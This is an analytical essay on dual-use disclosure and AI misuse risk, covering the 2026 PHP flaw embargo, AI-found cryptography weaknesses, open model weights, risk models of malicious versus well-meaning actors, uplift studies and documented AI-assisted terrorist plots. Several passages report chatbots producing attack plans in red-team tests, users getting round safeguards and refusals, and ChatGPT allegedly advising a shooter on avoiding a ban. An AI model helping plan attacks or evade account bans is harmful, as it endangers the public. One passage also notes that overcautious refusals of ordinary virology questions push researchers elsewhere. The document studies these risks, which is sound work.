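In a recent software case, nearly a hundred parties held information about a security flaw. In August 2026 the security firm Calif, working with AI tools, reported a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaw could let strangers run their own code on other people's web servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. The PHP team prepared fixes for this flaw and a related one, and shared them under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date, so that everyone could protect their systems at once. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, attributes the secrecy to how quickly AI models can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack.

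The embargo was due to end on Thursday, 22 October, but more than one person broke it that Tuesday. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a Hacker News user had posted about the flaws to warn people who update PHP on a regular schedule that this update was urgent. The user had not known about any embargo, and apologised. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, adds that screenshots of an attack tool leaked the same day, and that the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws were real. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day.

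Another company, Chainguard, didn't wait even for the earlier date and published fixed versions of PHP on Wednesday morning, about six hours before everybody else. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other firms had confirmed attacks already under way, that much was already public, and that the usual guidelines allow early release in such cases. He had discussed it with several other researchers and made the fixes available to everyone. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there had been only probing, with no confirmed attacks, and that Chainguard had acted "unilaterally without any communication with the PHP team". Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately.

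None of these people seem to have wanted the flaws exploited. The forum user broke a norm he or she had never heard of, while Lorenc knew the norm and thought the facts justified an exception, which is closer to the unilateralist's curse. With close to 100 companies in the embargo, the one most convinced that early release would help was likely to be overconfident. The disagreement was mainly over whether anyone had a working attack, which a call to the PHP team might have settled.

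It is harder to tell how much the leak helped attackers. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, and says mass activity began shortly after the official fixes came out. R was therefore above zero, and even a perfectly coordinated release would have alerted attackers. The leak also warned defenders, and companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. But according to Daubois, the leaks got the severity right and most of the details wrong, and the most repeated protective advice applied to only one of the two flaws.

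On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, a headline on Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers. The leak may have done more to deprive defenders of a day of preparation than to give attackers a new capability.

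The flaw's earlier history is evidence against too much restraint. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The security team needed consensus, but it could not choose between several imperfect fixes and feared picking the wrong one, so the work stalled repeatedly. Requiring consensus gives every member something like a veto. The team is now changing its processes so that a majority can decide.

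### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Chainguard says that one of the original researchers told it on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That same night, the company found the flaw independently, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic request to look for serious problems. This matters for secrecy because knowing that there was something to find was apparently most of what Chainguard needed.

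This is awkward for anyone who wants to warn the public about a weakness without revealing it. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

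The two companies kept the method secret and published the remedy, a faster move to newer cryptographic standards that do not share the weaknesses. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. This follows Lewis and colleagues' advice quite closely, because defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, while attackers learn little more than that an attack exists. After the PHP case, that knowledge looks more valuable than it once did, though a new mathematical result is presumably much harder to reproduce than a software flaw.

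Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so others may too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, and the companies cite her point that a slowdown would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her position fits the second formula because careful disclosure lowers D, while stopping research leaves R unchanged, or raises it if defenders learn of a weakness only when someone uses it.

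The companies say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. That is a deference norm, and it has a good chance of lasting with so few holders. People in other countries may be less satisfied with it, because a government that reads its rivals' messages can have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

### Open model weights

A developer can also disclose an entire AI model by publishing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see what these people ask, cut off a dangerous user or take the model back.

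If several developers have similar models, they face the same kind of decision as the virologists did about the method. Each developer weighs the benefits of release against the risk of misuse, and the most optimistic one decides for all of them. One such developer is the research team in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, which publishes a biological AI system to save lives. The team supplies D, and the bioterrorist who downloads the system supplies A.

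The case for openness is that attackers are a small minority of the people who download a model. A hospital or a volunteer software project can use one to look for flaws in its own systems without sending private data to a company or asking the company's permission. Outside researchers can examine the model directly and check its developer's claims. People in countries that a company doesn't serve also get access, and a handful of firms have less control over a technology everybody may come to depend on. These benefits are part of V*, and for many models they probably make it positive. In that case, a norm of withholding the weights would do harm.

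The case for restraint rests on how long a disclosure stays useful to attackers and how many attackers it helps. The PHP flaws become less useful as people update their servers, but model weights stay useful, and people may find better ways to use them. Weights can also make up for skills that an attacker lacks. By Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, publication adds most to the risk when there are many unskilled attackers, since few of them could train such a model themselves.

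Whether publishing a model helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the ability in question. In software, a single fix can protect millions of sites, so a model that is good at finding flaws may help defenders more, at least those who install updates. In biology, a model might help someone design a pathogen in weeks, while a vaccine would take months to test and make. A model can have both abilities, and the developer can't publish the weights for only one of them.

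One option between release and secrecy is to give defenders access first. OpenAI did this for PHP, through a programme that lets open-source projects use cybersecurity models OpenAI otherwise restricts. If developers published such models only after defenders had used them for some months, attackers would find fewer flaws left to exploit. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender, and people without the right contacts would wait longest. Developers would also have to agree on the delay, because any one of them could end it by publishing early.

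## Which group is the larger risk, and how AI changes the balance

When a developer publishes a powerful model, nearly everyone who downloads it means well. As a group, these people have far more opportunities to cause a disaster than the few who want one, but each is much less likely to do so. Researchers disagree about which of these facts matters more.

### Five hundred doomsday buttons

Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that error could become a greater threat than terror once dangerous technologies are widely available. Few terrorists would want to destroy the world, but anyone with access to the technology could make a mistake.

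Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have a "doomsday button" that would cause total destruction. Each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that all 500 avoid this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of disaster is over 99% per decade.

The people in this example press the button by accident, whereas the virologist would press it deliberately, expecting to save lives. A cover over the button would prevent many accidents but would not stop her. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of error because one person is enough to press the button.

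The calculation also assumes that the 500 people err independently. If they instead work in 50 teams of ten, and everyone in a team always makes the same mistake, there are only 50 separate chances of an error and the risk falls to about 39%. If all 500 watch the same warning system and press only when it fails, the risk is 1%. Real errors often have shared causes. Torres mentions that instrument failures and misread data have brought the world close to nuclear war, and a faulty instrument can mislead everyone who relies on it.

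Uncertainty about the 1% has a similar effect. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of disaster in the first decade is 52%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that people are careless, and if they are careful, 500 buttons are fairly safe.

The 99% figure is therefore sensitive to its assumptions, but a 39% or 52% chance of total destruction per decade would still be appalling. The weaker part of the argument is the 1% figure, which Torres chose for illustration. If each of the 500 people had a one in a million chance of pressing the button, the combined risk would be 0.05%.

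### How rare a mistake has to be

We can compare the two groups by asking how much risk one more person with access adds on average. Let m be the share of people who are malicious, q the chance that a malicious person succeeds, and e the chance that a well-meaning person causes the same harm by mistake. Malice adds about m × q per person, and error adds about e.

Bostrom guessed that somewhat more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences. If m is one in a million and q is 10%, malice adds a risk of one in ten million per person. An e of 1% is 100,000 times larger, so error is by far the greater risk in the button example.

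But e should fall steeply as the harm becomes more obvious. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, with the same errors as before, a well-meaning person carries out an act with a V* of −3 about once in 740 chances. At a V* of −5, the rate falls to once in 3.5 million, and at about −5.2, error and malice contribute equally to the risk. The exact crossing point is unreliable because it depends on how often people make enormous mistakes, which nobody has measured. The general pattern is more believable. Well-meaning people are probably the larger risk when an act's harm is hard to see, and malicious people when the harm is obvious.

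### Why malice may be worse per person

Counting disasters also leaves out how bad each one is. The virologist wants her virus to be mild, and if people start dying she will warn the authorities and help them stop it. The man wants the deadliest virus he can get, will keep the release secret, and can try again if it fails. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, he has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

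Very capable AI could make the difference even greater. A careless person in control of such a system might cause human extinction by accident. A malicious one would be more willing to run that risk, and might want something worse, such as a tyranny that inflicts suffering indefinitely. The malicious person also has a reason to make the result permanent, while people who mean well usually want to be able to correct their mistakes.

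Malicious people may also be more common among those with access than in the general population. Some seek out dangerous tools, and there is some evidence that people with callous or manipulative personalities are more likely to seek power and get it. If so, one in a million is too low a value of m for those with access. Vetting could lower m, at least in laboratories that do it well.

These are good reasons to count one malicious person as far more dangerous than one well-meaning person, but they don't show that malicious people are the larger risk overall. A virus that spreads by itself can kill millions whatever its maker wanted, and in such cases the much greater number of well-meaning people matters again.

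### The risk chain

The number of people in each group who could carry out a disaster depends on how hard it is to cause. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model a biological attack as a chain of N steps from intention to release. They ask whether the attacker is more likely to be one of many weak actors or one of a few powerful ones.

They assume that power, meaning roughly an actor's skill and resources, follows a power law. There are many weak actors, and each tenfold increase in power cuts their number by the same factor. The chance of passing a step, s(x), follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for weak actors and then climbing steeply towards one as power x increases. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the share of successful attacks from actors of power x is proportional to:

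x^(−a) × s(x)^N

The first factor, where a is a positive constant, favours weak actors because there are so many of them. The second favours powerful actors, and this effect grows with every step.

The next table shows this with invented numbers for three groups: 100,000 amateurs who pass each step 10% of the time, 1,000 trained scientists who pass it 50% of the time, and 10 governments that pass it 90% of the time. It gives the average number who succeed if they all try once.

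| Steps | Amateurs | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 63 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 16 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Amateurs contribute the most risk in the short chain of steps, scientists in the middle ones, and governments in the long ones. Two groups contribute equally when the number of steps is N = log(n₁/n₂) / log(s₂/s₁), where n is the size of each group and s is its chance of passing a step. Amateurs and governments contribute equally at 4.2 steps.

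Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the culprit in a biological attack would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. They add that weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. An AI system that does a step for its user in effect removes that step. In the table, when a chain is cut from six steps to four, the governments succeed only 1.2 times as often, the scientists four times as often and the amateurs 100 times as often. AI could also make steps easier without removing them. If amateurs passed each of six steps 20% of the time instead of 10%, they would succeed 64 times as often.

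The model is about attackers, but it also applies to well-meaning people, who need fewer steps because they don't have to avoid suspicion. The virologist, for example, can order her materials openly and ask colleagues for help. If AI removes steps that both groups need, such as designing the virus, well-meaning amateurs may become able to release one before malicious amateurs can, though the well-meaning ones would still have to misjudge the act before doing any harm.

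### One very hard step

Sandberg and Nelson find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. An amateur's overall chance of success can't exceed their chance of passing that step, however much help they get with the others.

Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that a new organism's spread depends mostly on its surroundings, so nobody can calculate it from the design. Finding out takes slow, expensive testing, which he thinks is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. AI would not help much, because the missing data has to come from the real world. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could make a new organism capable of a global catastrophe, which would rule out malicious amateurs and everyone who means well.

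He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors account for most of the danger. They actually expect a powerful culprit unless the chain is short, which is closer to his own result.

If Montague is right, the lone virologist's virus would probably die out. But his reasons for ruling out well-meaning people are weaker than his reasons for ruling out poorly equipped ones. She wants her virus to spread, so a well-funded team with the same aim would have as much motive to test it as a weapons programme would. Scientists might also have created mirror life for ordinary research if others had not warned them, which suggests that a catastrophe might not require anyone to design an organism to cause harm. And his argument covers only novel organisms with global effects, so it has little bearing on smaller attacks or known diseases.

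### Too much attention to the lone attacker?

Nelson returned to the question of actors six years later in a magazine article, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). Hersman and Nelson complain that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and give much less attention to states, terrorist groups, and chemical or explosive weapons. They warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be practicing for a biological one, and that tests designed only for the worst case would miss this.

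The risk-chain model supports part of Hersman and Nelson's complaint. A pandemic weapon probably requires a long chain, and lone actors should matter least when the chain is long. Yet several of the best-known studies combine lone actors with pandemic weapons. This can be reasonable for an AI company, because a government with its own laboratories gains less from a chatbot than an amateur does. A study of what AI adds should therefore examine weak actors closely, even if strong ones account for more of the total risk. Hersman and Nelson do not estimate how the risk divides between weak and strong actors, partly because the relevant intelligence is secret.

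Their list of neglected threats also has no place for people who mean well.

### How much skill AI supplies

Experiments can partly answer whether AI is shortening the chain. The best uplift studies so far have tested novices, and their results differ greatly between computer work and hands-on laboratory work.

The largest gain was on tasks done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets with only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants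 reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the systems' safeguards. Only ten people did the written tests, each sometimes with AI and sometimes without, so the exact ratio is less certain than the general finding.

The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the measured uplift may understate what a more skilful user would gain. A system that can do a whole task by itself also leaves the user less to do than one that only gives advice.

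In the laboratory, the gain was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks. The tasks resembled the steps of making a virus but used a safe substitute, and the AI systems had their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

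So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a small loss or a substantial gain, but probably not with anything like the fourfold gain on computers. People with AI did get further through most of the procedures, though both groups still named YouTube as their most useful resource.

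One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and co-workers, reviews the participants' conversations and finds that the AI systems often gave wrong advice. It also finds that newer systems are more accurate, which makes the trial less reassuring because developers are already fixing the problem. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues, argues that inexperience was never a dependable barrier, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. That is an informed judgment by practising scientists, not an experimental result, and it conflicts with Montague's view mainly because he is concerned with new organisms.

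A third kind of study tests planning. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked 527 people with limited training to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans people wrote with AI from the start and for plans they revised with it.

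Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and a retest found no material uplift. The experts rated the model's instructions as good as an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. Good instructions alone therefore did not make the plans much better than internet research did. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades reflect what experts think would happen.

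All three studies measured novices. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Because they already have laboratory skills, they may gain more than novices from the same advice. These experts are the scientists in the middle column of the risk-chain example. Even a modest improvement in their chances could matter more than a large one for amateurs.

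The participants were also presumably not terrorists, and those who wrote attack plans were role-playing. A determined attacker might work at the problem for years, but would have to do so in secret.

### From skill to risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how a larger gain would affect attacks by lone actors and very small groups. It assumes an AI system that enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Hong and colleagues found nothing close to that with mid-2025 systems.

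If AI reached that level and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the number of people able to make such a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Average deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters) gave a lower median estimate of 0.6% for the yearly chance.

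In this estimate, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes the newly capable are less likely than specialists to attempt an attack. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected risk to rise more slowly than skill, which makes sense if causing an outbreak takes more than skill. They thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

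Righetti counts only attackers, yet almost all of the 981,000 people would mean well. The estimate assumes that 20% of attacks cause an epidemic, so a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic implies about a 5% yearly chance of an attack, or roughly one in 19 million per person per year. If well-meaning people released a virus by misjudgment at that rate, and their releases were as likely to cause an epidemic, the two groups would be equally dangerous.

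One in 19 million is a very low rate of error, and the true rate could be lower still, because most people who can make a virus never consider releasing one to help others. Nobody seems to have estimated this rate nearly as carefully as the rate for attackers. It would be premature to say that malice is the larger risk only because researchers have quantified it.

### Better judgment, or the same mistake many times over

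An increase in the number of capable people raises the danger from both groups, so the balance between them also depends on how AI affects people's judgment. If five well-meaning people could each carry out an act whose true value, V*, is −1, halving their errors in judging that value lowers the chance that at least one of them goes ahead from 58% to 11%.

That gain may not last if AI also lets many more people act. With 100 people and the same halved errors, the risk is 90%. To keep the risk at 58% as the number of people rose from five to 100, AI would have to reduce their errors by nearly 60%.

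There is good evidence that AI can improve some judgments. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A separate comparison on questions from that summer found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

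AI systems have done much worse at judging research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety projects. The best system agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Wang repeated the test on three newer systems in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and the third scored below it.

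The virologist's decision partly resembles both tests. Whether regulators will approve her vaccine within five years is a forecasting question, and an AI system could probably help her with it. Whether her experiments are good enough to rule out a dangerous mutation is closer to judging a research plan. Forecasters can learn from thousands of past questions with known answers, but there are few recorded releases of self-spreading vaccines to learn from. AI may therefore be least reliable on the most important part of her decision, yet its good record on other questions gives her a reason to trust it.

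If many people take advice from the same system, their errors also become partly shared. The table shows the effect for five people and a V* of −1, with the size of each person's error held constant.

| Part of the error variance that everyone shares | At least one of five goes ahead alone | Majority of five votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

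Partly shared errors weaken both the unilateralist's curse and the remedy of voting. When half the variance in errors is shared, a vote is still better than individual action, but it goes wrong more than three times as often as a vote among independent judges. Five virologists who consult the same AI system may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Malicious people can use AI forecasts too, to choose a plan that is more likely to work.

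### How long companies keep control

The lag between the best closed models and the best models with published weights roughly indicates how long a company can keep a capability behind its own safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag in early December 2026 at about three months for the best Chinese model and six for the best American one. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) gave a longer lag for cybersecurity alone in October.

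These figures compare test scores, and neither specifically measures help with laboratory work. They also measure time from when a closed model becomes available to the public. Companies have stronger models that they have not released, so a capability may exist for some time before that point, though outsiders would not have it unless somebody stole the weights.

Even so, a lag of a few months is short compared with the time it takes to study the danger. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. At the lags measured in 2026, open models would have roughly caught up with the models they tested by the time the results were published.

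The loss of control probably matters more for malicious users, who have an obvious reason to remove a model's refusals. The virologist has no reason to remove a warning that might save lives. But if a company's system keeps refusing her ordinary questions about viruses, she may well switch to an open model from which someone else has already removed both the refusals and the warnings.

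## What recorded AI-assisted plots show about motive

Some people have already used AI to prepare attacks. Police statements, lawsuits and interviews with former fighters give some idea of how they used it and, less often, why they wanted to attack.

### Three stages of evidence

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) sort the evidence for claims about AI misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

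| Stage | Question | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the AI system help with this misuse at all? | Experts try to get it to help |
| Performance | How well does it help? | Benchmarks, experiments, comparison with other tools |
| Observed use | Do people misuse it this way in practice? | Monitoring by companies, investigations, incident databases |

Plausibility is now fairly easy to establish for terrorist attacks. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). A month earlier the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 AI systems with hundreds of prompts that imitated people organising terrorism, and 60% of the systems failed (Kitson 2026, *Almost two-thirds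 of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*). In its earlier test of 27 models, about a third gave helpful responses. The higher failure rate doesn't show that AI systems became less safe, because the later test covered nearly five times as many and the added ones may have had weaker safeguards.

Uplift studies measure the performance of volunteers rather than attackers. Only observed use involves people with real motives, but Goldstein and Sastry warn that evidence from such use is subject to selection effects, because people who misuse AI usually try to hide it.

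### A dozen plots in Europe and North America

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), was published in late October and examines observed use of generative AI in violent plots in Europe and North America. They included plots in which AI played an operational part and excluded its use for propaganda. They report "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots since the beginning of 2025, then analyse twelve. The two counts are compatible, and the difference of one case does not affect the discussion below.

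Renard and his co-authors think AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities". *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) supports this view with a separate database, describing a notable rise that year in the number of attackers and plotters who used AI to prepare. They used it to learn about weapons and avoiding detection, to visualize their intended attacks, and to refine their plans in conversation.

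Some of that rise would have happened even if AI did not help attackers. As chatbots become ordinary tools, more plotters will have used one, just as nearly all have used a search engine. Police have also had more reason to search suspects' chat histories.

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (2026) counts 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 74 attacks and disrupted plots that year. Together that is 119 in one year, or about 218 over the 22 months up to ICCT's publication if the pace held. ICCT's dozen plots would be between 5% and 6% of that total. The true share is probably higher, since ICCT can include a plot only if somebody has disclosed the use of AI. The comparison is rough because the three counts use different definitions and the totals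 leave out Britain and Canada.

The evidence in a single case can be very thin. ICCT opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police said an extremist ideology motivated the suspect, who "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack". They had released few other details.

We also can't tell from the dataset which kind of lone actor is more common among people who do harm with AI. Renard and his co-authors chose plots that were terrorist or extremist, so everyone in the dataset has roughly that kind of motive. A virologist who used AI to design a vaccine would not be included, however many people it killed. This is a sensible way to study terrorism, but it means that well-meaning people are absent because of how the plots were chosen.

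### Motives that are hard to classify

A dataset of extremists might still help to separate ideologically motivated actors from malicious ones. But an ideological label is weak evidence of which kind an actor is, because it identifies the cause an attacker claimed, not how sincerely they believed in it. The Palm Springs bomber, who also used an AI chat application, left an unusually clear account of his values.

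European security services find the labels increasingly hard to apply. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries. The services still most often ranked jihadi terrorism as the top threat, but the boundaries between ideologies were blurring. Officials now also speak of nihilistic violent extremism, which the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator calls "violence for the sake of violence" (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). Europol keeps no statistics on it because definitions differ and some of the acts are ordinary crimes.

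Cook describes a 16-year-old boy in Finland who stabbed three fellow pupils in 2025. He allegedly wrote in a manifesto that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". An EU document mentions no political motive. Authorities in Italy said a 15-year-old had planned a murder to become notorious online.

These boys fall somewhere between malicious and reckless. If they wanted status, the harm was a means to a private gain, which sounds reckless. But the online communities involved award status for hurting people, so the gain is hard to separate from the harm. The boy in Finland might have been satisfied with equal fame for something harmless. If so, an offer of attention from somewhere else might have dissuaded him, though it would not dissuade a person who wants deaths. Neither boy seems to have thought he was helping anyone.

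Researchers have begun to treat such people separately. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), by Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, introduces a report that compares how four categories of threat actor exploit AI tools. Comparing categories is a better way to study motive than using a single list of terrorists, although all four cover only threat actors.

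### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not point to a credible and imminent plan. The company later found that the shooter had opened a second account.

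OpenAI now faces multiple lawsuits over its and ChatGPT's role in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarises an investigative report alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that in December a coalition of American prosecutors cited the shooting in letters urging AI companies to strengthen their safeguards.

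The lawsuits raise the separate questions of whether OpenAI knew enough to warn somebody and whether ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly. The usual idea of uplift fits the second question badly, because shooting people at close range requires little expert knowledge. If ChatGPT contributed, it may have done so more as company than as a source of instructions. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) examines that kind of influence. It recommends that developers test how their systems behave in long, escalating conversations and find ways to intervene beyond refusing a request or closing an account.

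The shooter's motive does not clearly fit any of the sincere types. Police named no motive in the weeks after the attack, and OpenAI mentioned violence in its account of the ban but no cause that the violence was meant to serve. Malicious is the closest of the four types, since the shooter must have known what the shots would do, but this is inferred from the act, which is weak evidence of the shooter's state of mind. Mental illness could also make any of the four types a poor description.

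OpenAI had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations eight months before the shooting, but the public learned of them only because of the shooting. If the shooter had lost interest, the ban would have stayed in the company's files with every other ban for violent content. We would need to know about those other users to work out how often such a person goes on to kill, and OpenAI's staff would have needed that rate to judge the danger well.

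### What former Boko Haram members describe

The most detailed evidence of observed AI use concerns a group rather than lone actors. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, and published the results in July 2026. She held 57 interviews in all. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, but Juelich dates them to the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

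HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises Juelich's findings. Both factions used AI before, during and after their operations to get help with weapons, plan tactics and review what had gone wrong. Their specialist AI units put questions to the systems and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists had come to train selected members, who generally found ways round the systems' refusals. Juelich did not test whether they could do the same with the latest safeguards.

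Former members said that with AI the group had made its explosives more powerful and learned to attack in smaller units. One recalled sending 200 fighters and losing 60, and learning "with the help of AI" that sending 20 could be better. The group might have learned this from its heavy losses anyway. The stronger explosives are harder to explain without AI, but the foreign contacts who brought AI training came by the same routes as earlier visitors who taught weapons skills, so some of the improvement may be due to the contacts themselves. Juelich does not claim that AI made possible any attack that would otherwise have been impossible, and her study does not measure how much AI helped.

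AI also helped the group harm itself. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could get over trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. Whoever approved this wanted to win a battle and misjudged the danger to the group's own fighters.

These men's motives look more ideological than malicious. One former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." But the members worked within a hierarchy, and ordinary fighters generally could not use the AI tools themselves. They passed their questions up the hierarchy and acted on the answers. As in Aum Shinrikyo, this thorough deference served leaders who wanted to cause harm.

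The factions' use of AI has stayed conventional, though some members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. Lack of knowledge may not be the main reason it went no further. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits and resources, and risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately. A lone actor has no such ties to protect. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* adds that terrorist groups seldom include elite scientists, and that experimenting exposes the groups to surveillance. It also argues that AI lets less-trained people do work that once required experts, so the lack of scientists may come to matter less.

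Interviews like these have biases, since all 27 people had left the group, were willing to talk, and were recalling events from memory. Some may have exaggerated how advanced the group was. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that it is generally hard to get people to talk about this, and that almost a decade of work on the group made it possible. Few researchers have such access, which is a reason to expect that other groups use AI in ways nobody has documented.

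### Where are the well-meaning users?

Documented cases of well-meaning people causing serious harm to others with AI are very hard to find. The nearest is probably Chainguard's early release of its PHP fixes, since the company had found the flaw with an AI model and seems to have meant well. But nobody has shown that the early release hurt anyone.

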